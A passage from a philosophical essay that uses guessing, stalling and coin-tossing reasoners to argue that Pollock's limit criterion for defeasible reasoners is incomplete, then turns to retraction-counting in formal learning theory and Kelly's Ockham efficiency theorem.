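At stage 1,000, reasoning has contributed to three of H's 1,000 verdicts. After one second it has contributed to nine in a billion, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. Because the other verdicts are coin tosses, the proportion of wrong verdicts approaches one half with probability 1. Taken as a whole, H's answers never become better than guesses, although every question has a settling time.

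H eventually becomes and stays right about each question, but there is no stage from which it is right about all of them. The criterion requires only that each question settle. Requiring all the questions to settle by the same stage would not repair it, because no machine could meet that requirement in a rich language. If R were right about every entry in the guidebook from stage 1,000,000 onwards, we could find out whether any given entry was warranted by running R for a million steps and reading its verdict. This is impossible, because no machine can even list the warranted entries.

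A machine does not, however, have to guess at any stage. The toy reasoner for the guidebook is never right about all the entries at once, yet it has a reason for every verdict it gives. So H, like every reasoner for the guidebook, has no single date by which all its verdicts have settled, but its guessing is avoidable.

### What a finite record can show

Suppose an examiner records every verdict a reasoner makes through some stage t. However good or bad the record is, we can describe two reasoners that would have produced it. One gives the recorded verdicts through stage t and then copies R, so it satisfies the criterion. The other gives the same verdicts and then rejects everything forever, which violates the first clause if at least one proposition is warranted. We could program both, because a finite record fits in a lookup table.

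The examiner's record therefore cannot establish whether the reasoner satisfies the criterion, even if it contains three thousand years of correct answers or three thousand years of errors. This conclusion holds only if some reasoner can satisfy the criterion for these inputs. If none can, we know without any record that this reasoner fails.

Claims about long-run frequencies have the same property. Any finite series of coin tosses could be the start of an endless series in which heads come up half the time, or a tenth of the time. Statisticians can still test a coin because they assume, for instance, that the tosses are independent and the chance of heads is constant. The examiner could also make an assumption, such as that the reasoner is either R or G. A thousand questions with known answers would then identify the reasoner almost beyond doubt, once R has had its second to settle them.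 But this would not help the examiner apply the criterion, since R and G both satisfy it.

The examiner might do better by reading the reasoner's program. Pollock's claim that OSCAR is adequate rests on a proof about how it works, not on a record of its answers, and the proof that G satisfies the criterion is similar. Such proofs are possible for particular programs, but no general method can determine whether a program satisfies the criterion. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Take any program M, and build a reasoner that copies R while running M one step further at each stage. If M ever halts, the reasoner rejects everything from then on. This reasoner satisfies the criterion if and only if M never halts. An algorithm that could decide, for every reasoner, whether it satisfies the criterion could therefore also be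 used to decide which programs halt.

### Wrong, unsupported and long-lasting

Many of G's early conclusions are wrong, meaning that they differ from the verdicts of the ideal graph. None of them rests on a reason, and all of them last a very long time. The example is striking partly because it combines these faults, but each can occur without the others.

| Conclusion | Wrong? | Unsupported? | Long-lasting? |
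|---|---|---|---|
| The birdwatcher accepts at stage 3 that all swans are white | Yes | No | No |
| The toy reasoner accepts an impossible villager whose first disproof comes extremely late in the list | Yes | No | Yes |
| A reasoner accepts an unwarranted proposition on a coin toss and drops it ten steps later | Yes | Yes | No |
| G accepts a warranted proposition because the coin landed heads | No | Yes | Yes |
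| G accepts an unwarranted proposition because the coin landed heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Early mistakes alone don't make a reasoner bad, since in a rich language R has to make mistakes too. The birdwatcher's mistake at stage 3 was a reasonable response to all the arguments available at the time.

A mistake also doesn't show bad reasoning merely because it lasts. The toy reasoner will believe in an impossible villager for longer than 3,170 years if the first disproof comes that late in the list. The objection to G must be that its delay was avoidable. R settled all 1,000 questions within a second, and G's coin tossing postponed the right answers by more than three thousand years. If R itself settles a question only after stage N, a G that runs R in the background settles it no later than R does.

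*My Wild and Reckless Youth*, an autobiographical essay, makes a similar complaint about "Traditional Rationality", its name for the informal standards by which scientists judge themselves. By those standards, the writer could have spent thirty years on a silly idea without doing anything wrong, as long as he tested it honestly and gave it up when it failed. The essay objects that this lets science advance but is hard on the people who lose the thirty years. The fault here too is delay, but Traditional Rationality does at least require scientists to be honest about what a theory predicts and to accept a disproof when it arrives, whereas G can ignore a disproof it already has.

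Lack of support is a fault even when the conclusion is correct. About 500 of G's 1,000 verdicts are right from the start, and if only errors counted, we could not criticise G for any of them. But G reached them in the same way as the wrong ones and has no way to tell which are which. Pollock objected to picking a belief at random even when the evidence is evenly balanced, and G does so when all the evidence is on one side.

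Fixing one of these faults may leave the others. If we forbid a reasoner to accept anything without an argument, we exclude G's coin tosses but still allow a reasoner that accepts nothing until stage 10²⁰ and then copies R. That reasoner never holds an unsupported belief, but it is useless for 3,170 years. If we instead forbid guessing after the first second, a reasoner may still hold baseless beliefs during that second, when a billion steps of reasoning might have given it something better.

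### Whether the criterion is false or incomplete

What G refutes depends on what the criterion is supposed to do. Someone might make any of these claims for it:

- *Necessity*: every good defeasible reasoner satisfies the two clauses.
- *Sufficiency*: every reasoner that satisfies the two clauses is a good one.
- *Maximality*: we cannot reasonably require anything more than the two clauses.

G satisfies the criterion's clauses but is not a good reasoner, so the clauses are not sufficient for good reasoning. They may still be necessary, since only a good reasoner that violated one of them would show otherwise. A defender of Pollock can therefore say that the criterion is a correct requirement but leaves something out. This defence works only if Pollock did not claim or imply that the criterion is sufficient.

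Pollock's wording comes closest to maximality. He writes that "the most we can require" is that the reasoner systematically modify its beliefs so that they approximate the warranted set "more and more closely", and he introduces the two clauses with the words "more precisely". A critic who takes this literally can argue that if the clauses are the most we can require, G has done everything we can require of it, and we have no grounds for complaint.

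But maximality, taken literally, is false. We can also require a reasoner for the guidebook to reject an impossible entry by the stage at which the numbered list of strings reaches that entry's first disproof. The toy reasoner meets this requirement and both clauses. G violates it whenever the coin lands heads on an impossible entry whose first disproof comes before stage N. The requirement concerns only which verdicts the reasoner gives and when, so maximality is false even if we restrict it to requirements on output.

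The passage makes better sense on a narrower reading. Pollock is replacing the demand for a complete list without mistakes, and he asks how close a defeasible reasoner can come to the warranted set. If we consider only the verdict the reasoner eventually settles on for each question, the most we can require is that it be right. On this reading, "the most" refers to the final verdicts, and Pollock can still add requirements about how the reasoner behaves before it reaches them. G then shows only that he needs some requirements of this kind.

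The two clauses are meant to make the phrase "more and more closely" precise, but they do not require steady improvement, so they allow G to come no closer to the warranted set for 3,170 years. Requiring improvement at every stage would be a mistake, because good reasoning can temporarily lead away from the correct verdict. The birdwatcher was right to reject "all swans are white" at stage 2, but accepted it at stage 3 after finding a good argument against Herbert. A requirement that allowed this temporary loss but excluded G's long stagnation would need some measure of progress, which Pollock's formulation does not provide.

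### "Justified" and "warranted" in Pollock's clauses

Pollock's clauses also use "justified" where the proof about G has "accepted", but this difference does not exclude G. A coin toss is not an argument, so it cannot make a proposition justified. Suppose G constructs no arguments before stage N and then starts R from the beginning. Before N, only G's inputs are justified for it. Afterwards, the same propositions become justified for G as for R, N steps later. G satisfies both clauses because they restrict only what is justified for G, not what it believes without justification.

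However, an agent that acted on G's coin tosses would violate Pollock's separate rule that agents should act on what is currently justified. Unlike the two clauses, that rule applies at every stage.

We can even have the reasoner support its guesses with arguments. Suppose its inputs include a record of one coin toss for each proposition, and it has a built-in rule that heads on toss k is a defeasible reason to believe the kth proposition. It also has a rule that supplies an undercutting defeater for every such inference, on the ground that coin tosses don't indicate whether the propositions are true. Until stage N, the reasoner makes only coin inferences. It then constructs the defeater for each inference it has made, stops making coin inferences, and starts R.

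Nothing defeats these undercutting defeaters, so every coin inference is defeated in the ideal graph. The warranted conclusions about the original subject matter are the same as they would be without the coin rule. After stage N, the reasoner discards its finitely many guesses and settles each question correctly, so it satisfies both clauses. But before stage N, every guess that came up heads was justified in Pollock's exact sense.

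Pollock could reply that the coin rule is not a genuine reason. In a 1992 passage that Prakken and Horty quote, he says that defeasible reasons are logical relationships between concepts. On his view, it is part of the concept of red that something's looking red is a reason to think it is red. No concept connects heads on the fourth toss with the colour of swans. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts his account of reasons, but it relies on that account, because the two clauses alone do not exclude the coin rule.

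The test also depends on what "warranted" means. Hitchcock (1999), in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*, reports that *Cognitive Carpentry* calls a conclusion warranted if it is justified at some stage of the reasoning and stays justified from then on. The book reserves "ideally warranted" for a conclusion that has an undefeated argument among all those the reasoner could produce. Under the first definition, every reasoner satisfies the first clause, because it requires only that conclusions that eventually stay justified do so. The second clause would exclude only a reasoner whose verdict on some question never stopped changing.

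On that version, the criterion would have a worse problem than the guessing reasoner. It would also pass the birdwatcher who derives theorems of arithmetic forever and so never considers Herbert's testimony, because "all swans are white" would count as warranted. The criterion has to compare a reasoner with the ideal graph to measure anything, and Pollock does define warrant by that graph in the 2000 paper that contains the two clauses.

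### Which reading fits Pollock better

In *How to reason defeasibly* and later, Pollock calls reasoners that meet the criterion "adequate". This is the best evidence that he treated the criterion as sufficient, since "adequate" ordinarily means good enough. But if OSCAR is adequate because its verdicts settle correctly, then by the proof above, a version of OSCAR that tosses coins until stage 10²⁰ is adequate too. A reader who took Pollock's proof as evidence that OSCAR reasons well would have to conclude that the coin-tossing version also reasons well.

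Logicians often use "adequate" more narrowly, for a proof system that proves the right set of formulas, even if it takes absurdly long. A program that searches blindly through every string of symbols is complete for first-order logic, though nobody would choose it for practical work. If Pollock was using "adequate" in this way, his proof shows that OSCAR aims at the right set of conclusions and can reach it question by question, but it doesn't show how well OSCAR reasons in the meantime.

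The rest of Pollock's work fits this narrower use. Hitchcock explains that Pollock treats rationality partly as the solution to a design problem, and that the basic problem is how an agent can interact with its surroundings so as to stay in existence. Pollock also gives his agents quick, inflexible routines for forming beliefs and acting, Hitchcock says, because an agent that had to reason before taking its hand off something hot would be badly burned. A designer with these concerns could not regard 3,170 years of coin tossing as a success. According to the annotated list on Pollock's website, *Publications* (2013), his book *Thinking about Acting* (2006) similarly asks what an agent should do "given that I am who I am, with all my actual cognitive limitations", rather than what an ideal agent would do.

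Pollock's theory therefore already contained grounds for rejecting G, including his rule that an agent should act on its currently undefeated conclusions, his account of what counts as a reason, and his concern with agents that have limited time. It is more plausible that he left these out of the two clauses because he had stated them elsewhere than that he thought them unnecessary. On that reading, the criterion is incomplete as a standard for reasoners, and G does not show that it is false. G does refute the claim that satisfying the two clauses is enough to show that a reasoner reasons well, which a reader could easily infer from the words "adequate" and "the most we can require".

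## The view that every interim conclusion needs a reason

The guessing reasoner passes the limit criterion because nothing it does before stage N counts. One way to exclude it is to judge a reasoner at every stage as well as in the limit. A standard for each stage is already available, since a conclusion is justified at a stage if it is undefeated relative to the arguments built so far. Pollock holds that these are the conclusions the reasoner ought to believe. Adding the limit criterion gives a view with two requirements:

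- *Interim rule*: at every stage, the reasoner accepts a conclusion if and only if that conclusion is justified at that stage.
- *Limit criterion*: the reasoner's verdict on every question eventually settles correctly.

A reasoner can meet either requirement without the other. The guessing reasoner settles correctly but breaks the interim rule, while the birdwatcher who generalises from white swans and then derives arithmetic forever follows the rule but may never settle correctly.

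A reasoner can follow the interim rule because it refers only to arguments the reasoner already has. Pollock argues in *Rational Cognition* that a rule no real agent could follow is not a norm of rationality. He therefore rejects the common demand that a rational agent believe all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and suggests that it should update its beliefs as it discovers those consequences. Real agents also could not follow a rule to accept only warranted conclusions at every stage. For Pollock, the norms that guide an agent step by step concern justification rather than warrant.

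### Why the coin tosses break the rule

When the guessing reasoner starts on a question, its graph contains its inputs but no arguments. A conclusion that is not an input needs at least one undefeated argument, so accepting it because a coin landed heads immediately breaks the interim rule. With 1,000 questions, the chance that the coin never lands heads is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. If the guessing reasoner also runs a good reasoner in the background, it sometimes breaks the rule on tails too, by rejecting a conclusion for which it has an undefeated argument.

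Pollock gives an example of a belief with the same fault in *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, a later chapter of the same book. It "just pops into" Jones's head that 312,642 redheads live in New Zealand. Jones knows little about New Zealand, so he has no reason to think the number wrong, but he has no reason to think it right either. Pollock says we would not regard the belief as justified.

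This view conflicts with "negative coherence theories" of knowledge, which treat every belief as justified until the believer has a reason to give it up. Reasoning then serves only to remove beliefs, and the guesses would be acceptable until the reasoner found a reason against them. Pollock uses the case of Jones to show that such theories are wrong about people, but he is less sure about other agents. If an agent formed beliefs in such a controlled way that none ever just popped into its head, he sees no obvious harm in letting it treat all its beliefs as justified by default. This concession does not cover the guessing reasoner, which produces hundreds of baseless beliefs.

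In Pollock's account, chains of reasons end in perception, so requiring a reason for every conclusion does not start a regress. When a book looks red, the visual experience itself justifies the belief that the book is red, and the person does not need a further belief about how the book looks. The guessing reasoner also has an experience when it sees a coin land heads, but that experience justifies at most the belief that the coin landed heads, not the conclusion the reasoner adopts because of the toss.

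The quick, inflexible routines for forming beliefs that Pollock describes raise a harder problem. A fielder judges where a ball will land without constructing an argument, and people accept such judgments unless they have a reason not to. Someone might therefore describe the coin as another such routine. If the reasoner knows that its verdicts come from a coin, it has a reason to ignore them. If it does not know, the interim rule gives us little to object to, because Pollock assesses only how reasoning treats what these routines produce, not whether their inner workings are rational.

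We can still object to the design. The fielder's routine is fast because it assumes that nothing will deflect the ball, which is usually true, whereas the coin relies on no assumption about swans, villagers or anything else it is used to decide. To exclude this version of the guessing reasoner, Pollock needs a way to assess how an agent is built as well as which arguments it has.

### Acting before the reasoning ends

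The interim rule matters because an agent uses its conclusions while still reasoning. Pollock therefore has the agent act on whatever conclusions are justified at the time, even though more reasoning might defeat them. He later describes a generally intelligent agent as an infinite loop, unlike a program that solves a problem and stops. The agent can set a problem aside when it has a solution, but it may have to return to the problem later.

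The same is true of plans. After an agent constructs a plan, it looks for "threats", or ways the plan might fail. No general procedure can confirm that there are none, so the agent must assume defeasibly that the plan is safe and repair or withdraw it if a threat turns up. The agent also cannot insist on the best possible plan, because it might still find a better one at any time, so Pollock asks it to adopt a good plan provisionally.

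*Epistemic Cognition*, Pollock's technical description of OSCAR, explains that each question the program generates for itself can carry one instruction for what to do with an answer and another for what to do if the program later withdraws that answer. The second instruction may repair some of the damage from acting on the withdrawn answer, though some actions cannot be undone.

Pollock does not call an agent irrational for acting on a belief it later withdraws if the agent lacked an observation or the time to reason further. Neither excuse applies to the guessing reasoner, which can have all the relevant information and three thousand years to think and still act on a coin toss.

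The "if" in the interim rule needs a qualification, because a reasoner can have a reason to depart from the rule. Mathematicians often hold off on accepting the conclusion of a long proof even when they can find no mistake in it, because they know that long proofs tend to contain slips. In Pollock's theory, this knowledge cannot be a defeater, because deductive steps have no defeaters. *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* instead treats the caution as practical reasoning that overrides the default rules until someone has checked the proof. An investigator may likewise keep a promising theory for a while despite an objection he cannot yet answer, if he has overcome similar objections before.

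### A reasoner that stalls

A reasoner can keep the interim rule perfectly and still reason badly. Suppose a birdwatcher's notebook contains a hundred sightings of white swans and Herbert's statement that not all swans are white, with equally strong reasons on each side. A stalling reasoner deals with the notebook as follows:

1. It infers from the sightings that all swans are white.
2. For the next 10²⁰ steps, it derives "P or not-P" for one sentence P after another.
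3. It then starts a good reasoner from the beginning and follows it from then on.

Herbert's statement is among the inputs from the start, but it counts against the generalisation only once the reasoner infers from it that not all swans are white. Until then the graph contains no defeater, so "All swans are white" is justified throughout the 10²⁰ steps, as is every instance of "P or not-P". The stalling reasoner never accepts anything without an undefeated argument and never rejects a conclusion that has one. It also satisfies the limit criterion, by the same proof as the guessing reasoner, because the trivial theorems it has collected do not affect the status of anything else.

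At a billion steps a second, the reasoner believes for about 3,170 years that all swans are white, although one inference from what is in its notebook would have led it to withhold judgment.

Counting errors would not identify the problem with this reasoner either. By the end of the stall, it has one unwarranted conclusion and about 10²⁰ that are warranted and necessarily true. Pollock considers a similar case when he asks whether a good agent is one with a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. An agent could achieve a perfect ratio by believing every sentence of the form "P or not-P" and nothing else, but it would be no better at getting anything done. He concludes that an agent should pursue interesting truths, which are those that help it decide how to act.

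A second reasoner might draw the conclusion about swans and have to act immediately. Like the stalling reasoner, it has an argument for the conclusion and none against it, so the conclusion is justified for both. Pollock's excuse about lack of time fits only the hurried reasoner, since the stalling reasoner had plenty of time and wasted it. The interim rule gives the same result for both because it depends only on how the arguments in the graph bear on one another.

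A defender of the rule can accept all this and reply that the belief about swans is justified during the stall, but that the reasoner conducts its inquiry badly. This reply fits Pollock's theory, which separates what to believe, given one's arguments, from which arguments to construct. His norms for drawing conclusions are often permissions. For example, if something looks red to you and you have no reason to think it is not red, you may believe that it is red. A reasoner that never draws a permitted inference has not violated the permission. So to criticise the stalling reasoner, we need rules about what to think about next.

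### Reasoning from questions

Forbidding trivial derivations could block useful proofs, since a useful proof may pass through a trivial step. A reasoner required to rule out every defeater before accepting anything might wait forever in a rich language. Pollock instead lets the agent's questions direct its reasoning. *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* describes a hypothetical agent that reasons at random from what it perceives and uses any helpful conclusion it happens to reach, and calls this arrangement "grossly inefficient". In his design, the part of the agent that makes plans sends questions to the part that forms beliefs. Someone planning to make a sandwich, for instance, may need to know where the peanut butter is.

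The agent then reasons forwards from its inputs and backwards from these questions to others whose answers would settle them. If it wants to know whether P and Q are both true, it takes an interest in P and in Q separately. When forward reasoning produces a conclusion that matches one of these interests, the agent uses it to answer the question that led to the interest.

In *Epistemic Cognition*, whenever OSCAR makes a defeasible inference, it also starts a backward search for defeaters, which are reasons against the conclusion or reasons to distrust the inference. Given the birdwatcher's notebook and the question whether all swans are white, OSCAR would infer the generalisation from the sightings and search for reasons to think that some swans are not white. Herbert's statement bears directly on that. No question concerns "P or not-P", so the backward search gives OSCAR no reason to spend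 time on it.

The program still has to decide which of many possible inferences to make first. Unless the programmer changes the setting, it ranks each item in its queue by the formula

priority = strength / complexity

Strength is a number from 0 to 1. A conclusion's strength usually measures how well the undefeated arguments support it, and a question's strength measures the priority of finding an answer. Complexity is roughly the number of symbols in the sentence, not counting brackets. OSCAR therefore tends to work with strong, short sentences first. Once it has an answer to a question, it lowers the priority of looking for further arguments, and if the answer has a deductive proof, it stops looking for them.

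We can calculate how much this ranking alone would reduce stalling if trivial theorems got into the queue. If Herbert's statement has a strength of 0.9 and a length of ten symbols, its priority is 0.09. A theorem "P or not-P" has strength 1. If P has k symbols, the theorem has 2k + 2, so its priority is 1/(2k + 2), which is greater than 0.09 only when k is 4 or less. With a vocabulary of twelve symbols, there are 22,620 strings of up to four symbols, and most of them are not sentences. If OSCAR handles each theorem once, it will reach Herbert's statement after at most a few tens of thousands of steps, instead of 10²⁰.

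A statement of forty symbols with the same strength would have to wait much longer. Its priority would be 0.0225, so theorems in which P has up to 21 symbols could go ahead of it. There are more than 10²² strings of up to 21 symbols. Most of these are not sentences, but the calculation shows that ranking by strength and length does not reliably prevent an enormous delay. The restriction to matters of interest does more to prevent it, because it keeps the theorems out of the queue.

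How well that restriction works depends on the agent's interests. Pollock says that the whole point of forming beliefs is to help an agent solve practical problems. Hitchcock finds this too narrow, because the ancient Greek cosmologists wanted to know the shape of the earth and how the cosmos began without any practical purpose. He is surely right that such curiosity can be rational. But if an agent may be curious about anything, it may be curious about 10²⁰ instances of "P or not-P", and its reasoning will stall even though it is driven by interests. To exclude this agent, we would have to criticise its interests or the priority it gives them.

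People can also override the usual order of their reasoning, as students do when they answer the easy exam questions first. The same power lets a scholar avoid thinking about possible difficulties for a favourite theory, a temptation that Pollock says every scholar has felt. A scholar who gives in never constructs the damaging arguments, and so may, like the stalling reasoner, accept only what the arguments constructed so far support. Pollock thinks there should be limits on an agent's power to direct its own reasoning, but says it is not clear how to set them.

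### Norms and engineering choices

Pollock gives some of these rules more support than others. He argues that any practical agent, not only OSCAR, must direct its reasoning towards information it can use. He also argues that some order of reasoning must be built in. An agent that always had to deliberate about what to think about next could never start, because that deliberation would require beliefs it could acquire only by earlier thinking.

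These arguments do not show which order a reasoner should follow. According to *Epistemic Cognition*, choosing the ranking is part of programming OSCAR, and a programmer can change the ranking's details without changing the architecture. Pollock's only justification for his measure of complexity is that it "seems to work reasonably well" and roughly reflects how people set priorities. So he gives a normative argument for reasoning from one's interests, but little more than an engineering argument for the ranking formula. If an order of reasoning is merely convenient, we have no grounds for calling a reasoner irrational for using a different one.

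### Where the rules get their authority

We can ask of any rule of reasoning, including the interim rule, why a reasoner should follow it. Pollock answers by comparing reasoning to language. Speakers know how to form sentences, though few could write out the grammar. They often leave sentences unfinished or make mistakes, but they can usually recognise a mistake when they think about it. Linguists use these judgments to work out the rules that speakers have mastered, which they call "competence", as distinct from "performance", which is what speakers actually say. Pollock proposes that philosophers study reasoning in the same way. On his view, people have a largely innate knowledge of how to reason, and the norms of human rationality describe that knowledge. Philosophical intuitions about examples come from the ability to notice departures from it.

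An experiment by Wason illustrates the distinction. Subjects see four cards, showing red, black, a spade and a diamond, and say which they must turn over to test whether all the red cards are diamonds. Most choose the red card and the diamond. They should choose the red card and the spade, because a spade with a red side would disprove the hypothesis, whereas nothing on the other side of the diamond could. Pollock points out that people see this once someone explains it, which he takes to show that they have the competence to solve the problem even though they perform poorly.

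The same test could give some authority to rules about the order of reasoning. A birdwatcher who had spent a week on trivial theorems and then noticed Herbert's statement would probably admit that they had gone about things the wrong way. But Pollock would have to show that people regard departures from OSCAR's ranking as mistakes. Showing that the ranking resembles how people set priorities is not enough, because that may be a fact about performance.

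Hitchcock objects that this account makes rationality depend too heavily on how human psychology happened to evolve. A norm that only describes how human reasoning works when nothing interferes has the same status as the statement that a car turns left when the driver turns the steering wheel left. The statement may be correct, but it does not show whether a steering wheel is a good way to control a car. Natural selection does not guarantee that human reasoning is well designed, since it also left people with the appendix and male nipples. Using evolution to show that our norms are correct would also be circular, because scientists relied on those norms to develop the theory of evolution.

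Pollock shares some of this concern and calls a purely human standard "parochial". His example is the rule that lets us infer not-P from "if P then Q" and not-Q. Psychological evidence suggests that people have to learn to use this rule. If we built an agent that was otherwise like a person but had the rule from the start, we would not call it irrational for differing from us.

Pollock's reply, which Hitchcock also regards as the solution, relies on his idea that rationality solves a design problem. We ask what an agent with beliefs and preferences would need to change the world to its liking, and judge its way of reasoning by how well it serves that purpose. Pollock admits that agents have different design goals. A kamikaze robot, for example, is not meant to survive. But he argues that the same abilities, including defeasible reasoning and long-range planning, would help agents with many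 different goals in a complicated world. The resulting standard does not depend on copying human beings.

Hitchcock's charge of circularity also applies to some extent to this reply. We have to use our own norms of reasoning to show that one design would work better than another, so the argument could not persuade someone who rejected all of those norms. But unlike a mere description of human competence, it can still expose faults in some of them, because our reasoning might show that an agent would do better with a different rule.

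Another answer comes from Pollock's view that basic reasons are part of our concepts. On this view, an agent that decided what was red by tossing coins, and recognised no other reasons, would lack our concept of red. Evolution would have determined which concepts people have, but not which norms go with a given concept. This is a possible reply to Hitchcock about perception and other basic reasons, but it does not help with stalling, because a stalling reasoner can recognise all the right reasons for and against "all swans are white" and merely put off considering some of them.

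The design approach gives grounds for criticising both reasoners. An agent that acts on coin tosses will do badly at almost any task, and so will one that ignores relevant information for 3,170 years. But a delay of ten steps would rarely matter. Between these extremes, how much delay is acceptable depends on what the agent is for and how quickly its surroundings change, and Pollock thinks no design goal is privileged over the others.

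## The view that a good method changes its mind as little as it can

The guessing reasoner and a good reasoner reach the same final verdicts by different routes. Formal learning theory, the mathematical study of how to get from observations to correct conclusions, compares such routes by counting retractions. It grew out of Putnam's and Gold's work on algorithms that may change their answers. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, uses the name "convergentism" for the wider tradition, which goes back to C. S. Peirce and judges methods of inference by their ability to converge to the truth across a range of possible situations. Among methods that converge, the view discussed here prefers those that need the fewest retractions in the worst case and, if two methods tie, the one that retracts earlier.

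Each stage in this theory adds one observation, whereas the limit criterion holds the inputs fixed and counts steps of reasoning. The basic theory ignores the time it takes to work out what the data imply. A method is any rule that assigns an answer, or "no opinion yet", to each finite series of observations. It retracts when it drops an answer, either for a different one or for no opinion. Going from no opinion to an answer doesn't count as a retraction.

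### Are all ravens black?

An ornithologist examines ravens one at a time to find out whether they are all black. We assume for now that she will eventually see a non-black raven if there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised June 2026) compares three methods she might use.

The bold method answers "all ravens are black" as soon as the first raven turns out to be black, and keeps this answer until it meets a counterexample. If all ravens are black, it never retracts. If the first white raven is the hundredth bird, the method retracts once, at that point, and is right from then on.

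The skeptical method outputs only what the observations entail. It outputs "not all ravens are black" once a white raven is observed, and until then it gives no answer. It never retracts, but if all ravens are black, it never answers the question. A method that need not find the truth can trivially avoid retractions, so learning theorists require a method to converge to the truth before they count its retractions.

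The contrary method answers "some raven is not black" while every raven it sees is black. It cannot do this forever, because it would then be wrong forever if all ravens were black. So there must be some number k such that, after k black ravens in a row, it answers "all ravens are black". Two retractions can then follow:

1. The first k ravens are black, and the method drops "some raven is not black".
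2. The next raven is white, and the method has to drop "all ravens are black".

| Method | Most retractions if all ravens are black | Most retractions if some raven is not black |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 1 |
| Contrary | 1 | 2 |
| Skeptical | 0, but it never answers | 0 |

No convergent method can make fewer retractions than the bold one in the worst case. Any such method must answer "all ravens are black" after some finite run of black ravens, and the next raven may be white.

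In the case where the contrary method retracts twice, it starts with a true answer, gives it up for a false one, and then returns to the true one. Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly call replacing a true answer with a false one a "regressive" change of mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports their proposal to minimise these changes in particular. The bold method never makes one here, because it drops its answer only when a white raven has proved it false.

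The same comparison works for a reasoner that receives no new information. The toy reasoner for the guidebook accepts each entry until it finds a disproof, so it needs at most one retraction per entry. Suppose that a program instead began by calling every entry contradictory, settled correctly on each, and never needed more than one retraction. It would use that retraction on each non-contradictory entry to drop its first answer. It could then never take back the answer "not contradictory", so the entries given this answer would form a mechanical list of exactly the non-contradictory ones. Church's theorem rules out such a list. The program must therefore retract at least twice on some entry, so here too an arbitrary denial requires more retractions than initial acceptance.

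### The efficiency theorem

Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, developed this comparison into a defence of Ockham's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler theories. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), he asks how a fixed preference for simplicity could help us find truths that may be complex. He answers that this preference reduces the number of times we have to change our minds before we reach the truth. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly state the result in a general form in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* (2010).

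Suppose a scientist collects ever more measurements and wants to know whether the law behind them is linear, quadratic, cubic, or of some higher degree. A very flat parabola can look like a straight line for a long time. In the theorem, an "effect" is something that may take arbitrarily long to show up in the data but stays on record once it does. The first effect in this example is a set of measurements that rules out every straight line, the second is a set that also rules out every quadratic, and so on. The theorem assumes that any possible world contains only finitely many effects and that these determine which theory is correct.

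A "skeptical path" is a sequence of growing sets of effects in which each new set changes which theory is correct. For example, the sets of effects for a linear, a quadratic and a cubic law form such a path. Until the last set is reached, the scientist faces the problem of induction, because the next effect could still appear at any time. The complexity of a world is the number of steps in the longest skeptical path from the effects seen so far to the effects in that world. Before any effects appear, a linear world has complexity 0, a quadratic world 1 and a cubic world 2. In the raven problem, a world with only black ravens has complexity 0 and a world with a white raven has complexity 1.

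Two rules then define a good method:

- *Ockham's razor*: give either the uniquely simplest theory compatible with the data or no opinion.
- *Stalwartness*: once you have given the uniquely simplest theory, keep it for as long as it remains the uniquely simplest.

We compare methods by their worst cases, meaning the most retractions each could need in worlds of complexity 0, in worlds of complexity 1, and so on. We repeat the comparison after every possible finite series of data, and only among convergent methods that have given the same answers up to that point. A method is *efficient* if no competitor has a better worst case at any level of complexity. It is *beaten* if some competitor has a better worst case at every level that is still possible.

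The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The method converges to the truth in every world the question allows.
2. It never gives an answer that the data have already refuted.
3. Each theory is correct for exactly one set of effects.
4. No skeptical path comes to a dead end early. That is, if a path is not part of any longer path, then the question has no longer path anywhere else. This must remain true whatever data arrive.

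Under these assumptions, a method always follows the two rules if and only if it is always efficient, and if and only if it is never beaten. Any convergent method that breaks either rule is therefore beaten at some stage, so Ockham's razor is required, not just permitted, for a method to avoid being beaten.

The proof rests on a forcing argument. Suppose that all the measurements so far lie on a straight line, but the scientist's method answers "cubic". The data could continue as follows:

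1. The measurements stay on a straight line. Since the method converges, it must eventually answer "linear", which is its first retraction.
2. Measurements then appear that rule out a straight line, and later ones continue to fit a quadratic. The method must eventually answer "quadratic", its second retraction.
3. Further measurements rule out every quadratic and continue to fit a cubic. The method returns to "cubic", its third retraction.

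A method that followed the two rules would have gone from "linear" to "quadratic" to "cubic", retracting twice. Starting with "cubic" adds a retraction, even in a world where "cubic" is true. It also adds one if the data stop after step 1 or step 2, so the method that starts with "cubic" does worse in all three cases. Data of the same kind can force any convergent method to retract at least twice in a cubic world, so no method can improve on two retractions there. The data can also make the wait between retractions as long as we like.

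The argument concerns only the worst case. If the first few measurements had ruled out both straight lines and quadratics, the scientist who guessed "cubic" would have retracted nothing. A contributor to *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that rules with so hostile a Nature look designed to make this version of the razor win. A reply in the same discussion is that, unlike many defences of the razor, the argument does not assume that simple worlds are more probable. That is an advantage, but without that assumption the theorem does not show how a method performs in typical cases.

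The forcing argument also applies to methods that choose at random. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly prove that the data can still force a convergent random method, with a probability as close to 1 as we like, to eventually give each theory on the path in turn, and so to change its mind. Randomizing therefore does not help here as it does in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random has a better worst case than one who follows a fixed plan.

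### Coins, silence and stubbornness

We can test the standard on three reasoners that put off good reasoning about ravens until stage N. All three converge, because they follow the bold method from stage N onwards.

- The *coin-tossing reasoner* tosses a fair coin after each raven to choose between "all ravens are black" and "some raven is not black".
- The *silent reasoner* has no opinion before stage N, whatever it sees.
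- The *stubborn reasoner* answers "all ravens are black" from the start and keeps this answer until stage N, even if it sees a white raven.

| Reasoner | Retractions if all ravens are black | Retractions if the first white raven comes at stage 100 | Retractions if the first white raven comes after stage N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 1, at stage 100 | 1, on seeing it |
| Coin-tossing | About N/2 expected | About N/2 expected | About N/2 + 1 expected |
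| Silent | 0 | 0 | 1, on seeing it |
| Stubborn | 0 | 1, at stage N | 1, on seeing it |

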